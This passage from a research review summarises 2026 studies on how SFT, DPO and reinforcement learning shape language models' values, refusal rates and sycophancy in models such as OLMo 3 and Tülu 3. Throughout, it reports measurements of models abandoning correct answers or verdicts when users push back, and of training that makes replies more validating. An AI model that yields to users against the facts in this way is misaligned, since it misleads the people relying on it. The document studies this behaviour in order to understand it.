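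A later experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), reported in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, separates the effects of the training method from those of the data more cleanly. They used opinion-poll questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They first used SFT to create eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with the Democratic majority ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 (at 0.5, the model sides with each group equally often). They then trained every version again on mixtures of the two groups' answers.

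A second round of SFT largely erased the starting preference. All eleven versions reached 0.5 when Democratic answers made up between 40 and 60 percent of the new examples. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they started, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. The value gap was the same for every pair, so the weaker effect of DPO cannot come from a lack of contrast in the data. But the training was narrow, and the test questions had the same meaning as the training questions. The models' preferences changed less on questions that the training did not cover.

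### Values and refusals in OLMo 3

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) studied the released model OLMo 3 7B Instruct and found that DPO clearly changed the model's values. Values related to safety, such as sensitivity to trauma and suitability for a user's age, rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks changed the values much less.

Their test used about 44,000 requests that each set two values against each other. A judge model rated how strongly the reply favoured each value, and the researchers ranked 265 values by how they did in these comparisons. A value can therefore fall in the ranking because others rose.

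They also tried to predict the changes during DPO from the preference pairs alone, without training the model. For each pair, they subtracted the model's activations for the rejected answer from its activations for the preferred one. They then compared the average difference with a direction in the activations that represents a value:

predicted change = average of (activations for preferred answer − activations for rejected answer) · direction for the value

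The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. With lists of only two numbers, an average difference of (2, 1) and a value direction of (−1, 0) give 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = −2, so this value should fall relative to one with a positive result. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. Similarly, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used the same family of preference data with Llama 3.1 8B and found that one method's predictions of how DPO would change the model's behaviour explained 90 percent of the variation (R² = 0.9).

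Sun and colleagues warn that the 0.741 probably reflects a single tendency to refuse requests rather than hundreds of separate values. In their test, refusing to help someone copy a protected work can count as strong respect for intellectual property, and refusing other requests can count as evidence of several other values. When a model refuses less often, all these values fall together. The researchers found that most of the change during DPO came from OLMo refusing less often. When they rewrote the test to avoid refusals, changes in values still partly followed the refusal pattern, which suggests a broader shift from caution towards compliance.

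In another experiment, they trained the SFT version of OLMo on pairs in which the preferred answer was safer than the rejected one, and the model became less safe. The preferred answers were less safe than the replies OLMo would have written on its own. Training on preference pairs can therefore make a disposition worse if the model's own answers are already better than the preferred ones.

### Do the two studies conflict?

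The OLMo findings contradict the idea that preference optimization rarely matters, but they fit the explanation that its effect depends on the preference pairs used. The two studies also measure different things. A model could start complying with more harmful requests without changing its position on immigration, and Bhatia and colleagues' questions would not detect this. Both studies found substantial changes during SFT.

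The unusual makeup of OLMo 3's preference pairs could account for some of the difference. In nearly half of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, so any consistent difference between the two models is repeated across about 125,000 pairs.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that a model can learn such a difference. They asked models factual questions and then challenged the correct answers with messages such as "That's wrong!" OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent after DPO. Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models raised the rate to 35 percent, and swapping the labels on those pairs lowered it to 0.6 percent.

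The preference pairs contained no explicit examples of a model giving in when challenged, and only 4 percent of the dataset was multi-turn conversations. But Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase in this behaviour that DPO did, so the contrast between the two models mattered more than the preferred answers themselves.

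The choice of models that wrote the preference answers had a similar effect on Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B. In the official version, DPO slightly reduced the rate of giving in. When Blank and colleagues replaced the preference answers with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled that rate.

These results weaken one part of Bhatia and colleagues' explanation. Comparing the positions two answers take can miss a signal that is weak in each pair but present across many. A preference dataset about arithmetic and recipes could conceivably make an assistant more cheerful if the model that wrote the preferred answers was consistently more cheerful than the model that wrote the rejected ones. Nobody appears to have tested this for positivity.

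No simple rule about the stages seems to hold for every behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked odd habits that Tülu 3 models had picked up from parts of their SFT data. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these habits and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict, but generally did not remove them.

### Different tests of sycophancy

Researchers who study sycophancy disagree about which stage causes it, partly because they use different tests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three model families on three benchmarks and found that the SFT versions were at least 92 percent as sycophantic as the versions after preference optimization. Blank and colleagues saw the sycophancy rate more than double in OLMo 3 7B, but in the tests by Yang, Zehr and colleagues, DPO raised that model's three scores by only 2 to 4 percentage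 points.

In the most similar of the three benchmarks, the user pushes back in four rounds of increasing force, up to citing a source. The SFT version of OLMo already gave in 60.5 percent of the time, against 12 percent in Blank and colleagues' test. A stage that looks decisive under mild pressure can therefore look unimportant under strong pressure. All three base models scored higher on this benchmark than their SFT versions, so the 92 percent figure does not mean that SFT created the behaviour.

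Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, also found that results differed between tests. In 13 models from five lineages, a claim placed before the question influenced every base model, and a professor's claim did so more than an unreliable person's. Giving up an answer after a plain objection was largely absent from base models but appeared in all the post-trained ones.

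They also note that how often a model changes its answer depends on how much the user's claim shifts the odds between the two answers and how much the model favored its own answer to begin with. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80 percent and the user's answer 10 percent, so the odds are 8 to 1. A claim that makes the user's answer four times as likely relative to the model's own lowers the odds to 2 to 1, and the model keeps its answer. If the odds start at 3 to 1, the same claim changes the answer. Post-training that makes a model more confident can thus make it give in less often without reducing how much the user's claim shifts the odds.

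### How much a model yields, and on which questions

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured how strongly models yield on average and how that yielding is distributed over questions. They tested 741 saved versions of 30 open models, 504 of them from pretraining.

The main test has 240 short first-person accounts. In one, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers insert the assistant's first verdict themselves, for example that this was wrong, so that every version starts from the same answer. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives its verdict again. They also run each account with the opposite verdict inserted. The amount of yielding is:

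amount = probability of changing the verdict after disagreement − probability of changing it after a neutral remark

In most lineages, the amount of yielding was already well above zero before post-training. The median size of the change from base model to released model was 0.11 across 29 lineages, with increases in some and decreases in others. Huang and Cai's results differ from those of Yao and colleagues, who found little yielding to a plain objection in base models. The inserted verdicts may explain some of the difference, because there is no reason for a base model to favour a verdict it did not generate.

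Yielding that appears before post-training may come from instruction data mixed into pretraining rather than from ordinary human text. In OLMo 3 7B, yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, just after the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first saved version.

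The pattern of yielding is the list of how strongly a model yields on each of the 240 accounts. To find out when the released model's pattern appears, Huang and Cai tried to predict it from earlier versions. They began with the earlier version's answers without pressure, which show where its verdicts are shaky anyway, and then added its pattern under pressure:

match = 1 − (prediction error with the pattern ÷ prediction error without it)

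The match is 0.03 if the error falls from 100 to 97, and 0.85 if it falls to 15. The median match was 0.03 for base models, between 0.39 and 0.89 for the released SFT versions of the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models, and between 0.78 and 0.97 for DPO versions in the recipes the researchers followed in detail. Reinforcement learning after DPO mostly left the pattern unchanged, although OLMo 2 32B acquired most of its pattern at that stage.

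Models built on the same base, Llama 3.1 8B, also responded differently to disagreement. After the user disagreed about the peanut cookies, the chance that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 12 to 94 percent, while the chance for Meta's Instruct model rose only from 49 to 60 percent.

An invented example shows how the amount can stay the same while the pattern changes completely.

| Account | Yielding in base model | Yielding after post-training |
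|---|---|---|
| Peanut cookies | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A broken promise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A borrowed car | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model's general tendency to yield and the exceptions to it may come from different features of the training data. A model could learn from almost any dialogue that the last speaker's view tends to affect what comes next, and this would make it yield on all kinds of questions. Which questions become exceptions could depend on particular conversations in post-training, such as examples in which an assistant stands firm about allergies. Huang and Cai did not test this explanation, because data, methods and training length all changed together in their model lineages.

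One comparison suggests that SFT and DPO are the stages that change the pattern. Five versions of OLMo 3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and they kept much more of the base model's pattern. Their match with it was between 0.33 and 0.94, calculated over all the kinds of pressure together.

The 0.03 figure is easy to overinterpret. It excludes whatever can be predicted from the base model's answers without pressure. Base models also mostly had no settled pattern to pass on, since even neighbouring pretraining checkpoints had little in common. A DPO checkpoint is nearly the finished model, so a high match there partly reflects how little training remained.

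Post-training could change the gap in positivity between languages without changing a model's average positivity, for example if Spanish and Chinese swapped ranks. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, the pretraining effects that survived post-training were differences in an average rate, so they do not show that a language gap would survive too. Huang and Cai's method could test this if researchers replaced the 240 English accounts with the same requests in many languages.

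### Side effects of training in one value

Training a model for one value can change others, including those closest to positivity. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train eight base and post-trained models on 15 values, one value at a time. For honesty, they collected existing preference pairs in which exactly one answer expressed honesty and labeled that answer as preferred, reversing the original label where necessary.

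On its own, this training affected base models most. The share of replies that expressed the target value rose from under 2 percent to between 5 and 11 percent in base models, but only from about 3 to about 4 percent in models that had already been through SFT or full post-training. Combining the training with an instruction to express the value raised the share to between 19 and 56 percent.

With this combination, training for any of the 15 values, even deception or violence, made the models' replies more empathetic and more validating, meaning that they affirmed the user's feelings or views. Related values, such as fairness and justice or innovation and creativity, also tended to appear together. Training for empathy, honesty or legality made models refuse more harmful requests, while training for creativity reduced refusals more than training for violence or deception did.

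Arora and colleagues interpret the extra validation as a sign of sycophancy. This is plausible, but a reply can acknowledge that a user is upset without agreeing with the user's mistake. The instruction could also have caused much of the effect. In the fully post-trained version of OLMo 2, the instruction alone raised expression of the target value to 54 percent, and adding the training raised it only to 56 percent. Comparing the trained models with untrained ones that received the same instruction would show how much of the validation came from DPO.

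None of the 15 values was optimism or cheerfulness. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, described by Arora and colleagues, in which several models trained to sound warmer and more empathetic made more factual errors and became more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues scored training datasets by how strongly they activated a pattern in the model associated with agreeing with users. The highest-scoring ones were SFT datasets with many words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun". This is only a correlation, and these datasets also contained more subjective material and more named characters than the low-scoring ones.

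What a value means is a poor predictor of how training a model in it will change the model's other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models separately in 49 values, using both SFT and DPO, and measured the effect on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values had a correlation of 0.05 with how much training in one changed the other. Similarity between the model's activations when it applied the two values had a correlation of 0.45. A developer who trains an assistant to be more optimistic would therefore need to test whether the training has also made it more flattering.
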